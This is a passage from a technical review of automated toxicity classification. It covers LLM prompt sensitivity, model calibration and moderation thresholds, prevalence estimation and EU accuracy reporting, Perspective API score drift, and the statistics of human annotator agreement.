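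Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model. With a simple prompt, Qwen3-4B flagged 63% of the toxic French comments and 10% of the harmless ones. After Delaval and colleagues added four examples to the prompt, it flagged 90% of the toxic comments and 32% of the harmless ones. Accuracy rose only from 77% to 79%, so a site tracking accuracy alone would not have noticed that false alarms had tripled. The results of DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, changed less.

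Plausible improvements can also backfire. When Yue and Vance told Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself, the false increase in its toxicity ratings with depth grew. Letting it reason at length before answering made the problem considerably worse. In TRuST, asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reason step by step lowered its recall from 83% to 67% and its accuracy from 77% to 73%.

Repeating the same prompt causes much less trouble. When Yue and Vance had Haiku label the 60,668 comments again in a later batch, 2.4% of the verdicts changed. If the changes went equally in both directions, about one in twenty flagged comments would have lost its flag. That may not matter much to a researcher, but it does to a user whose comment is affected. A site that uses a hosted model may also be affected by changes the provider doesn't announce. Repeatable verdicts can still be biased, since the word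 "you" affected Haiku's verdicts in the same way both times.

### Language models as annotators

Researchers increasingly use language models in place of some human labellers. GPT-4o labelled all 125,000 training comments in ToxiREX, and GPT-5.4-mini labelled the full collection in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. A classifier trained on such labels also learns the model's mistakes.

A model can also estimate how many people would object to a comment, instead of giving its own verdict. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as what percentage of women would find a comment toxic. They used 120 comments, each judged by at least 50 American crowd workers from the group in question. One answer from a good model was about as accurate as an estimate based on three to five women's own opinions of the comment. It was more accurate than one person's guess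 about the group, and people tended to guess too low.

Three to five opinions is a low bar. If a share p of the group finds a comment toxic, the average squared error of the share among n randomly chosen members is

p(1 − p) / n

With p = 0.5 and n = 4, this is 0.0625, which corresponds to a typical error of 25 percentage points. A model can be that far off and still be as accurate as four annotators. Adding annotators reduces their combined error, but running a model again doesn't reduce its error much, because its answers are nearly the same each time. Amin and colleagues found that averaging models from different companies helped a little, but often not enough to beat the best single model.

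For the same reason, ten answers from one model can't show how opinions vary among ten people. If people are asked only whether a comment is toxic, an accurate percentage of yes answers describes the spread. On a rating scale from 0 to 4, an average of 2 could mean that everyone chose 2 or that half chose 0 and half chose 4. Amin and colleagues tested averages, so their results don't show whether models can tell these cases apart.

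The models' estimates were most accurate for large, broad groups. On a second dataset, of conversations with chatbots, the open model GPT-OSS-120B made larger errors as the groups became more specific (for example, from college-educated people to college-educated black women), and was generally less accurate for smaller racial groups. Most models were also worse than people at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would disagree on. Reasoning sometimes increased these errors as well. Amin and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the models tended to shift from predicting people's reactions to checking the comment against a definition.

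It is much less clear whether models grade severity as people do. GPT-4o-mini graded the French comments from 0 to 10, using a description and examples for each level. Delaval and colleagues found the grades convincing but treated them only as an aid to the yes-or-no label, citing earlier evidence that such scores are unreliable when used with a threshold. Their human annotators gave no grades for comparison. Haiku's ratings from 0 to 100 matched the crowd's verdicts better than its four-option answers did, but those verdicts record only whether a comment is toxic. Neither result shows that people would find a comment graded 8 worse than one graded 6.

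### Disputed comments

A model can match the majority label on most comments without being able to judge the disputed ones. Suppose a test has 1,000 comments, and people all agree on 900 of them but are split over the other 100. A model that gets the 900 right and guesses at random on the rest will match the majority on about 95% of the comments.

A model can agree better with the crowd overall and still have a worse bias, because overall agreement doesn't reflect where the errors fall. When Yue and Vance made each model flag as many comments as the crowd did, Haiku agreed with the crowd better than Google's Gemma 3 did (0.31 versus 0.26). But Haiku's labels still showed toxicity rising with depth, while Gemma's showed it falling, as the crowd's did.

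The majority label on a disputed comment depends partly on which annotators are asked. If 55% of readers find a comment toxic, most of a random group of five annotators will label it non-toxic 41% of the time, and a model that answers "toxic" will then be marked wrong. With thousands of annotators, the majority label would be stable, and a model that matched it would have correctly predicted what most readers think. The other 45% would still disagree, and the site's operators would have to decide how much their view should count.

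## Can the scores be used to measure or moderate a whole site?

A site can use toxicity scores to decide what to do with each comment, or to estimate what share of all its comments are toxic. A model that makes many mistakes about individual comments can still get the total right. Wulczyn and colleagues' model flagged as many Wikipedia comments as there were attacks, although more than a third of its flags were wrong. The researchers chose the threshold for flagging comments so that these totals would match on Wikipedia, so they may not match on another site. Even when the totals match, a site that removes flagged comments can still remove harmless ones.

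### Choosing a threshold

A higher threshold spares more harmless comments but misses more toxic ones, so the right choice depends on how bad each mistake is. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, expresses this as a formula. Suppose a comment has a probability p of being toxic, leaving a toxic comment up costs M, and removing a harmless one costs W. Leaving the comment up then costs pM on average and removing it costs (1 − p)W, so removal is cheaper when

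p > W / (W + M)

If a missed toxic comment is five times as bad as a wrongful removal, the threshold for removing a comment is 1/6, or about 0.17. If a wrongful removal is five times as bad as a missed toxic comment, the threshold is about 0.83. How bad each error is depends on what the site's operators value, so no experiment can settle it.

The site can also pay someone to read the comment. Yadav's main example sets M at 5, W at 1 and the cost of a review at 0.5, and assumes that the reviewer's decision is final. The average costs are then:

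| Chance that the comment is toxic | Leave up | Remove | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.50 | Leave up |
| 17% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 | Review |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Remove or review |
| 90% | 4.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Remove |

With these costs, the site should leave up comments with less than a 10% chance of being toxic, remove those with more than a 50% chance, and have people read the rest.

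All this assumes that a comment's score is the actual probability that it is toxic on the site in question. If it is, Coral's default threshold of 0.8 makes sense for a site that considers wrongly removing a comment four times as bad as missing a toxic one. But if Jigsaw calibrated Perspective on data that was half toxic, as Hartmann and colleagues report, a comment that scores 0.8 has only a 26% chance of being toxic on a site where 8% of comments are toxic. Removing it makes sense only if the site considers a miss almost three times as bad as a wrongful removal. To remove only comments with at least an 80% chance of being toxic, the site would need a threshold of about 0.98.

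A site can check calibration by labelling a sample of its own comments, grouping them by score and comparing each group's average score with the share that people call toxic. The average gap, weighted by the size of the groups, is the expected calibration error. Yadav measured it for several systems on 435 comments from Civil Comments:

| System | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.95 | 0.09 |
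| Detoxify, version trained on Civil Comments | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| Detoxify, version trained on Wikipedia comments | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| Granite Guardian, a guard model from IBM | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Granite Guardian and the better version of Detoxify have almost the same calibration error, yet Granite Guardian barely ranks toxic comments above harmless ones. Good calibration alone therefore doesn't show that a classifier is useful. A program that gave every comment the site's average score would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't separate toxic comments from harmless ones. The table also favors Perspective, which was trained on Civil Comments, because half of the 435 comments were toxic, and Perspective's calibration assumes that mix. Yadav also tested fourteen large language models and found calibration errors between 0.05 and 0.19, but on only 56 comments.

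Sites can often correct poor calibration. Yadav mainly studied a cheap commercial model, which the paper doesn't name. When the model gave a comment a 97% chance of being toxic, on average only 49% of annotators had called it toxic. Replacing the model's scores with the frequencies observed in labelled comments, while preserving the scores' order, cut the calibration error on a random sample from 0.33 to 0.13.

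### Which comments should people check?

Moderators can read only a small share of a large site's comments, and many sites show them the ones with the highest scores. A comment that scores 0.99 is probably toxic, so a moderator who reads it will usually just confirm the model's classification. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tests showing moderators the comments the model is least certain about instead. It measures uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the score, so the most uncertain comments are those that score closest to 0.5.

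They called the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong the review efficiency. It determines how much the reviews help:

combined accuracy = model's accuracy + share reviewed × review efficiency

If a model is right about 95% of comments and people review 5% of all comments, correcting the model's mistakes raises accuracy to 97% if the model was wrong about 40% of the reviewed comments, but only to 95.5% if it was wrong about 10% of them.

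Kivlichan and colleagues trained ten versions of BERT on Wikipedia comments and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on Civil Comments, sending between 0.1% and 20% of comments to review. Choosing the uncertain comments rather than the highest-scoring ones gave a higher combined AUC at every review level. On Wikipedia, this change helped more than any improvement to the model. The researchers put the gain at more than 30 percentage points in review efficiency but only about 0.01 in AUC. As the share of comments under review grew, choosing the highest-scoring ones eventually became more efficient, because so many of them were false alarms. This happened at a smaller share on Civil Comments, where the standard BERT model without review had an AUC of only 0.78, compared with 0.97 on Wikipedia.

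The researchers used simulated reviewers who were always right instead of real moderators in this experiment. This probably exaggerates the benefit, since comments that confuse a model often divide people too. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit's moderators, finds that the cases they dispute are also harder for models. The method also doesn't suit a site where a moderator has to approve every removal, because moderators would never see the most obviously toxic comments. For such sites, Kivlichan and colleagues suggest sending moderators a mix of uncertain and high-scoring comments.

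Yadav's later experiment, also a simulation, separates two reasons for asking a person about a comment. People may disagree about it, or an automatic decision could be a serious mistake. The unnamed model's uncertainty did not help find the most disputed quarter of 142,658 comments (an AUC of 0.46, where chance is 0.5). Yadav then asked the model six narrower questions about each comment, such as whether it was a threat or an insult, and measured how uncertain its answers were. This raised the AUC to 0.75. The method didn't help with Perspective, whose uncertainty was already a better guide, and it failed on a hate speech dataset from another source.

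These narrower questions were no better than random choice at avoiding high-cost mistakes. Choosing the comments whose calibrated chance of being toxic was closest to 50% did not help either. With the costs in the first table, removing such a comment costs 0.50 on average, the same as a review, so the review saves nothing. At 17%, leaving the comment up and removing it each cost 0.83 on average, so a review saves 0.33. Sending reviewers the comments with the highest expected cost reduced the average cost by about 7.5% compared with random choice. Kivlichan and colleagues' rule suits a site that considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, because the cost formula then gives a threshold of 0.5.

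A site that wants people to decide the disputed cases needs to predict which comments they will disagree about, and a model can learn to do this. In *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024) trained a network to predict both toxicity and annotator disagreement, and used the predicted disagreement to guide reviews.

Outsiders can rarely see how a platform divides moderation between software and people. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) infers this from how long moderation labels take to appear on the social network Bluesky. Some labels appear within seconds, which suggests automation, and others take hours or days, which suggests that people are involved. Some of the long delays may be due to users reporting posts late.

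### Estimating how much of a site is toxic

Flagged comments consist of the toxic comments that a model catches and the harmless ones that it flags by mistake. With recall r, false-positive rate f and prevalence π, the flagged share of all comments is rπ + f(1 − π). Solving for the prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

The Wikipedia model has a recall of 0.63 and a false-positive rate of 0.0034. When it flags 0.904% of comments, the estimated true share is (0.00904 − 0.0034) / (0.63 − 0.0034), or 0.9%.

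The correction fails if the error rates come from a different site. In each row below, the true prevalence is 0.9% and the researcher uses the Wikipedia rates, but the model's actual error rates on the new site differ:

| Actual recall | Actual false-positive rate | Flagged share | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0.34% | 0.90% | 0.90% |
| 0.63 | 0.50% | 1.06% | 1.15% |
| 0.63 | 0.10% | 0.67% | 0.52% |
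| 0.50 | 0.34% | 0.79% | 0.71% |

In the second row, 16 extra false alarms per 10,000 harmless comments inflate the estimate by more than a quarter. Scoring more comments, even a billion, would make the 1.15% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

Changes over time are easier to measure if the error rates stay the same. The flagged share rises and falls with the prevalence, but less than proportionally, because the false alarms hardly change. If the prevalence doubled from 0.9% to 1.8%, the flagged share would rise from 0.90% to 1.47%, an increase of only 62%. But the error rates can change with a site's users and topics. For example, a site that attracts more writers of African American English may seem to become more toxic because classifiers raise more false alarms about their comments.

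The safest solution is to label a sample from the site itself, and a classifier can make this cheaper. Suppose that a site has a million posts and sorts them by score into three groups:

| Score | Posts | Toxic share | Toxic posts | Posts to label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 220 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 5% | 4,500 | 880 |
| Low | 900,000 | 0.05% | 450 | 900 |

In stratified sampling, people label 2,000 posts, divided among the groups as in the last column, and the site multiplies the toxic share they find in each group by the number of posts in it. A simple random sample would need about 10,000 labels to be equally precise, because most of them would go to low-scoring posts, which are almost all harmless. Stratified sampling remains valid when the classifier is poor, since people decide which posts are toxic, but it then saves less labeling. In practice, a site doesn't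 know the toxic shares in advance, so it will divide the labels less efficiently than in this example.

### Reporting accuracy under EU law

The European Union's Digital Services Act, fully in force since February 2024, requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The Act doesn't define accuracy. If a platform measured it as the share of correct decisions, it could remove nothing and report accuracy above 99%, because violations are rare.

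Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, propose that platforms report precision and recall. They argue partly from EU law, which has to balance freedom of expression against protection from discrimination. Removing lawful posts restricts expression and lowers precision, while missing hate speech weakens protection from discrimination and lowers recall. A single summary such as the F1 score would not show whether a platform removes too much or too little.

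The figures that platforms choose to publish may not show how accurate their moderation is. According to *The Gray Area*, Meta reports that, of the hate speech it removed, AI tools found about 95% before any user reported it. That doesn't show how much of the removed material was hate speech, or how much hate speech Meta missed. A platform could report the same 95% after removing 100 posts and missing a million hateful ones.

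To calculate recall, a platform divides the number of violations it removed by the total number of violations, which is the number of posts times the prevalence. EU law also protects the freedom to conduct a business, so a reporting duty shouldn't be needlessly expensive. Wei and colleagues recommend stratified sampling to keep the cost down, and they tested it in simulations and applied it to part of Reddit. The Act's wording still left them several ways to report recall. For example, it counts both illegal posts and posts that break a platform's own rules as targets of moderation, and recall can be very different for the two. A platform that labels its own sample also decides what counts as a violation.

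### Perspective as a research instrument

Researchers have used Perspective's scores in all these ways, usually without labelling a sample of their own. Hartmann and colleagues, in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, sorted the 241 papers they found by purpose. Perspective was one of the models compared in 83 papers. Another 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to measure toxicity in online discussions, and 29 to filter training text for language models. The other 18 were critiques. Any mistake by Perspective could therefore affect the results of the 140 papers that used it for evaluation, measurement or filtering.

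Researchers had good reasons to choose Perspective. It was free, returned scores in about a tenth of a second and needed no technical preparation. Jigsaw also published more than most companies do, including model descriptions, advice on thresholds, research papers and large labelled datasets. It disclosed its model's bias against sentences such as "I am a gay man" and then ran a competition to reduce such bias. In HateDay, Perspective usually outperformed the academic models. As more studies used it, new studies also became easier to compare with earlier ones. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's faults are so well documented partly because of Jigsaw's openness, and that closed competitors may be no better.

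*Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) scored 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose 23%, from 11.8 in 2009 to 14.5 in 2019. The researchers checked the scores against people's judgements and found a correlation of 0.63. Gervais and colleagues' F1 score of at most 0.33 for incivility in congressional tweets seems to contradict this.

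Both findings can be right. A correlation of 0.63 means the scores account for about 40% of the variation in people's judgements, which is too little to classify single tweets reliably. Averages over a million tweets can still reveal a trend if the errors stay similar from year to year. The errors might change, since a change of topic can raise scores without anyone becoming ruder. But the rise remained when Frimer and colleagues allowed for changes in negativity and moral outrage, and three simpler measures, such as counts of swear words, generally rose too. The direction of the trend therefore seems credible.

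The size of the trend is harder to interpret, because a 23% higher average score doesn't mean 23% more uncivil tweets. If civil tweets averaged 10 and uncivil ones 45, for example, the share of uncivil tweets would have risen from 5% to 13%. An average of 45 is realistic, since the tweets that Frimer and colleagues quote as highly uncivil scored 45.1 and 47.6. A study using the common threshold of 0.5 (50 on this scale) would have counted both as harmless.

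*Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) compared Perspective with GPT-4.1. Both showed similar differences between parties, but only GPT-4.1 showed a rise over time. The study attributes the missing trend to Perspective's instability over time, and a further difference between countries to its weakness in languages other than English. But if a single version of Perspective scored all the posts, retraining can't explain the missing trend, and the disagreement is some evidence against the rise.

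### Scores that changed

Retraining a classifier can change a result even when the texts stay the same. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, reran Perspective on the sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts, which language models are asked to continue. The number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676 in February 2023. The paper calls this a 49% fall, but its counts give 46%. About 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

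The newer scores may be more accurate, but mixing them with old ones makes comparisons unfair. HELM, a public ranking of language models, scored each model's output when it added the model and kept the result. HELM had been running for only about six months when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of all 37 models. The share of toxic texts changed for 13 models, and 24 changed places in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd, although its output was the same.

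Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish the texts along with the scores, record the date of scoring, and rescore older texts before comparing them with new ones. For a ranking like HELM, they also suggest keeping a fixed set of texts and rescoring it whenever a new model is added. If those scores have changed, all the older results need updating.

### One tool at every stage

Rescoring doesn't help when Perspective has also shaped what it measures. Hartmann and colleagues describe how developers used it to remove toxic text from training data and researchers then used it to grade the resulting language models. Suppose the filter wrongly removes many harmless texts about gay people. A model trained on the rest will write about gay people less often or less well. Its Perspective scores won't get worse, and may even improve, because it produces fewer of the sentences that Perspective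 wrongly scores as toxic. Human judgements of the output could reveal the problem.

A second classifier may not be an independent check. *Toxicity Begets Toxicity* (2025), a study of political podcasts, treated scores above 0.7 as toxic, following Perspective's documentation. The researchers checked these high scores with two versions of Detoxify, which agreed with nearly 93% of them. But Detoxify was also trained on Jigsaw's data, and checking only high scores can't reveal toxic passages that Perspective missed. The researchers also used human annotators, but told them to follow Perspective's definition of toxicity. Their labels can show whether the model applies that definition correctly, but not whether the definition suits political podcasts.

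Researchers were still using Perspective in its last year. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026), in a paper dated May 2026, used it to score posts about the 2024 US presidential election. From January 2027, nobody will be able to use Perspective to rescore those posts or score new ones, so anyone who wants to extend the series will have to score both the old and the new posts with another model. Hartmann and colleagues' archive can help relate the two sets of scores, because a new model can score the same texts. However, the archive contains scores and identifiers but not the texts, and some of the original posts may no longer be available. Perspective's versions had no public numbers, so the archive records the time of each query, between May and August 2026.

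## How far do human annotators agree that a comment is toxic?

People mostly agree that ordinary comments are harmless, but they often disagree about which comments are toxic. Because ordinary comments are common, two annotators can agree on 95% of a collection and still agree on only a third of the comments that either of them called toxic. Researchers use several statistics to correct for this, but these can give very different values for the same labels. Disagreement also limits what a classifier can achieve, since some people will disagree with any verdict it gives on a disputed comment.

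### Four measures of agreement

Suppose two annotators judge 1,000 comments. Each marks 50 as toxic, and 25 of these are the same:

| | Second annotator: toxic | Second annotator: not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: toxic | 25 | 25 |
| First annotator: not toxic | 25 | 925 |

Raw agreement is the share of comments that got the same label from both, here 950 of 1,000, or 95%. Much of this would happen by chance. If each annotator marked 50 comments at random, both would mark a given comment with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 and both would pass over it with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, so they would agree on 90.5% of the comments. Cohen's kappa measures how far the annotators got from chance towards perfect agreement:

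kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47

Free-marginal kappa uses the same formula but assumes a guesser would choose every label equally often. With two labels, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.90.

Krippendorff's alpha divides the actual disagreement (5%) by the disagreement that would result from shuffling all the labels among the comments (9.5%), and subtracts the result from 1. Here that gives 0.47, the same as Cohen's kappa. Alpha also works with more than two annotators and when each has judged only some of the comments, which is why Wulczyn and colleagues chose it for their Wikipedia data.

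Free-marginal kappa can flatter annotators when toxic comments are rare, because two people who hardly ever mark the same comment will still agree about all the harmless ones. Cohen's kappa and alpha have the opposite problem. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with describing how high raw agreement can go with a low kappa when one label is much more common than the other. For example, suppose that two annotators each mark 90% of the toxic comments and 5% of the harmless ones, independently of each other:

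| Share of comments that are toxic | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Free-marginal kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 5% | 90% | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.13 | 0.81 |

The annotators are equally careful in every row, but Cohen's kappa falls from 0.72 to 0.13 while the other two measures rise. An agreement figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which statistic it is and how the researchers chose the comments.

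### Agreement in real studies

Wulczyn and colleagues' Wikipedia labels have an alpha of 0.45, which they describe as typical of crowd work on toxic behaviour. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018), in *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, had students highlight the personal attacks in some of the same comments and got an alpha of 0.53. The table compares these two studies with three others:

| Study | Annotators | Training or screening | Comments | Agreement |
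|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wulczyn and colleagues | At least 10 crowd workers per comment | Entry test, then further test questions | Wikipedia comments, some random and some by blocked users; 11.7% attacks | Alpha 0.45 |
| Carton and colleagues | 40 students, about 4 per comment | None reported | 1,089 comments from the Wikipedia collection; about 45% with an attack | Alpha 0.53 |
| Xenos and colleagues | 5 crowd workers per post | Chosen for high accuracy | 10,000 random posts from Civil Comments, nearly all harmless | Free-marginal kappa 0.84, raw agreement 92% |
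| Atil and colleagues | 6 students | Three rounds of training | Texts from five older datasets; 48% toxic | Alpha 0.56 |
| Delaval and colleagues | A native French speaker and a second annotator | Second annotator described as qualified | 500 French forum comments, half of them toxic | Raw agreement 90%, Cohen's kappa 0.81 |

The 0.84 for Civil Comments is just the raw agreement of 92% on a different scale, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.45 for Wikipedia. Alpha for the same posts would depend on the share of votes that were "toxic". It would be 0.56 if 10% were, but only 0.16 if 5% were. Civil Comments annotators may well have agreed less about toxic comments than Wikipedia annotators did.

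The students' agreement of 0.53 isn't clearly better than the crowd workers' 0.45 either. Attacks were about four times as common in the students' sample, which could explain the whole difference. The students agreed less (0.41) about which words belonged to an attack, partly because people differ over whether to highlight small words such as articles.

Atil and colleagues trained six student annotators in three rounds, and the students' agreement reached an alpha of 0.56. The researchers list alphas of 0.46 for HateXplain, 0.51 for SBIC and 0.64 for ToxiGen, so the students' agreement was within the range of these other datasets despite the extra training.

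The French study's kappa of 0.81 is well above all the alphas in the table, and its balanced sample helps to explain why. The second annotator confirmed 97% of the comments that the first had called toxic, but also called 16% of the harmless ones toxic, mostly with the answer "maybe yes". In the full training set, only 4% of comments are toxic. If the second annotator judged those comments in the same way, the first would call 4% of them toxic and the second about 19%. Raw agreement would still be 85%, but kappa would fall from 0.81 to 0.29. (The drop would be smaller if the harmless comments in the sample were harder to judge than most.)

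*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example from the Davidson tweets. The crowdsourcing company reported 92% agreement among its workers. Yet a majority labeled only 5% of the tweets hate speech, and the workers unanimously gave that label to just 1.3%. At least one person therefore disagreed about roughly three of every four tweets that most annotators considered hateful.

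### Do annotators agree with themselves?

People also change their answers when asked about the same comment again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 American crowd workers judge whether 50 texts were offensive twice, two weeks apart. The workers gave the same answer 74.4% of the time, only slightly more often than two different workers agreed with each other (68.3%).

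Ordinary comments would give higher figures, because the researchers picked texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about. But an earlier study of hate speech that they cite found nearly the same self-agreement, 74.5%. People were also inconsistent on three language tasks that didn't involve offensive language, including judging whether one sentence follows from another, with self-agreement between 69% and 81%. The researchers also cite two studies in which people became less consistent as the gap between the two judgements grew.

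Annotators with a larger stake in the work have been more consistent. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (Arhin, Baldini and colleagues, 2021), the five authors labelled 100 texts from SBIC twice, at least a week apart. Two of them gave each text a single label and repeated 91% of their answers on average. The other three gave each text three labels, based on different rules, and repeated 86% to 89%. The most consistent of these three repeated 97% to 99%, so the gap between the groups may reflect the people more than the method. Delaval and colleagues' main annotator repeated 97% to 98% of 500 labels, despite being unsure about nearly 10% of the comments.

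Researchers rarely check whether annotators label the same item the same way twice. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported this self-agreement. Wulczyn and colleagues deleted the judgements of workers who gave the same comment contradictory labels. This is a sensible way to clean data, but their alpha of 0.45 therefore leaves out the most obvious inconsistency.

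Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use self-agreement to work out why annotators disagree about a text. Annotators who disagree with each other but stick to their own answers probably have different opinions. If they also contradict themselves, the text may be ambiguous, or they may be careless. To test this, two experts sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones. Their categories had no significant relationship with the agreement figures, and the kappa between the two experts was only 0.26 for the offensive texts.

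### What disagreement does to measured accuracy

To test a classifier, researchers usually reduce the annotators' votes on each comment to one label and count how often the classifier matches it. When annotators disagree, the result can be too low, because a handful of annotators may not vote as most readers would, or too high, because the single label leaves out the votes of everyone in the minority.

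Suppose that all readers consider 80 of 100 comments harmless, and that 60% of readers consider each of the other 20 toxic. A classifier that always matches the majority has an accuracy of 100% when measured against the majority label. But 40% of readers disagree with its verdict on each disputed comment, so it matches only 92% of all the readers' judgements. No yes-or-no classifier could do better, because if a share q of readers considers a comment toxic, a single verdict can match at most the larger of q and 1 − q of their judgements.

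This ceiling can be higher than the rate at which annotators agree with each other. If two annotators each depart from the majority view on a random 10% of comments, they agree with each other on only 82%, while a classifier that always predicts the majority view agrees with each of them on 90%. Delaval and colleagues infer from their agreement figures that no classifier could exceed about 90% accuracy on their French comments. However, the human labels came mainly from one person, who was 97% to 98% consistent. A classifier that learned this person's habits could therefore score well above 90%, although many other readers might still disagree with its labels.

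### Separating opinions from slips

Annotators may click the wrong button or change their minds from day to day, so it seems unfair to count every mismatch against the classifier. Gordon and colleagues therefore designed the disagreement deconvolution, a method to remove this inconsistency and test the classifier against people's stable opinions. They call a stable opinion a "primary label" and define it as the answer a person would give most often if asked about the same comment many times without remembering earlier answers.

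The first step is to estimate f, the chance that a vote differs from the annotator's stable opinion. Someone who judges a comment twice gives two different answers when exactly one of the votes is such a slip, so

rate of self-disagreement = 2f(1 − f)

Civil Comments contains 100,696 repeat judgements. Few comments have enough of them for a separate estimate, so Gordon and colleagues sorted the comments into 20 groups by how evenly the votes were split and estimated f for each group. In the group where 55% to 60% of the votes were for the same label, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives an f of 0.176. Across the whole dataset, f averaged 0.122.

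The second step is to correct the votes. If a share t of annotators has the stable opinion that a comment is toxic, the expected share of toxic votes is s = t(1 − f) + (1 − t)f. Rearranging gives

t = (s − f) / (1 − 2f)

For a comment with six toxic votes out of ten, t is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or 0.65. The split moves only from 60–40 to 65–35, so nearly all of the disagreement remains. But small minorities can disappear completely. For example, if one annotator in ten dissents and f is at least 0.1, the method treats the dissent as a slip.

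Finally, the researchers drew ten votes for each comment from the corrected shares and compared the classifier's verdict with each vote. They did this for a real neural network, built to a popular design from one of Jigsaw's competitions, and for an "oracle", an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority's verdict:

| Classifier | Compared with | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
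| Oracle | Majority labels | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Oracle | All individual votes | 0.697 | 0.710 | 0.413 |
| Oracle | Stable opinions | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |
| Neural network | Majority labels | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
| Neural network | Stable opinions | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |

The neural network's AUC falls from 0.973 to 0.726 when it is measured against every person's stable opinion. Even the oracle, which always follows the majority, reaches only 0.734, and removing annotators' inconsistency had raised that figure by less than 0.04. The oracle's recall is 0.494, so about half of all stable "toxic" opinions are about comments that most annotators considered harmless. A site that follows the majority perfectly would leave those comments up. By contrast, on a task where people identified which meaning a word has in a sentence, the oracle matched 99.7% of stable opinions.

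The fall in AUC overstates the problem. The oracle's accuracy is the best that any classifier could achieve, but its AUC is not, although Gordon and colleagues describe its results that way. The oracle answers only yes or no, so it can't rank a comment that 40% of people find toxic above one that nobody does. A classifier that predicted the share of people who find each comment toxic could rank them, and would have a higher AUC. Together, the oracle's three figures for stable opinions imply that it matches about 90% of those opinions, because most opinions are that a comment is harmless.

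The correction is also uncertain. When Gordon and colleagues estimated f a second way, by predicting each annotator's votes from those of similar annotators, the oracle's AUC rose to 0.806. They also checked the method on 577 comments that some annotators had judged at least three times, treating each person's most frequent answer as their stable opinion. The correction brought the oracle's AUC 35.5% closer to the value based on those answers. Most of the gap remained, so some of the disagreement that the method counts as stable may still be inconsistency.

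How much stable disagreement remains also depends on the comments. In the example with the 60–40 vote, 45% of all pairs of annotators would have different stable opinions. On the offensive texts that Abercrombie and colleagues used, people disagreed with themselves 25.6% of the time, so two people with the same stable opinion would disagree equally often. Different people actually disagreed 31.7% of the time. Under Gordon and colleagues' model, only about one pair in eight would need to have different stable opinions to produce that rate. The estimate is rough because it comes from 16 people and 50 texts, but it shows that inconsistency can account for much of the disagreement even on texts chosen for being disputed.

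People may also hold a stable opinion weakly. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone who wavers might accept either verdict, but their method counts this person as a firm supporter of one. The corrected figures might therefore overstate how dissatisfied a site's users are.

### Would better instructions help?

Unclear instructions could also cause low agreement. If they don't specify whether insults between friends count, each annotator has to invent a rule. Delaval and colleagues defined toxic content as anything that can cause distress or make people feel unwelcome, and their annotators still struggled to apply the definition. One wondered whether an offensive position on immigration was "objectively toxic or simply a viewpoint I reject". A more detailed policy could have settled that question.

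Attempts to improve the instructions have had modest results so far. Wulczyn and colleagues tried several versions of their question on 1,000 comments and kept the one with the highest agreement, but alpha was only 0.45 on the full collection. Gordon and colleagues cite an experiment by Ross and colleagues (2016) in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to raise agreement. Ross and colleagues concluded that annotators need a clearer definition, so the experiment may show only that this definition was too vague.

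Arhin and colleagues wrote new guidelines and used them to relabel 100 texts each from HateXplain, SBIC and Civil Comments. Under a strict rule, any offensive word made a text offensive. A relaxed rule let annotators rely more on their own values. Under a third rule, annotators considered how the text would come across if its writer belonged to the group it mentions. On HateXplain and SBIC, none of the rules led all the annotators to agree more often than they had in the original labels.

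This comparison puts the new guidelines at a disadvantage on HateXplain, because five people had to agree instead of the original three. Unanimity becomes rarer as annotators are added, and Arhin and colleagues found that on the HateXplain texts it fell from 81% with two annotators to 56% with five. The drop would be similar if each annotator dissented at random on one text in ten, since two would then agree on 82% of texts and five on 59%.

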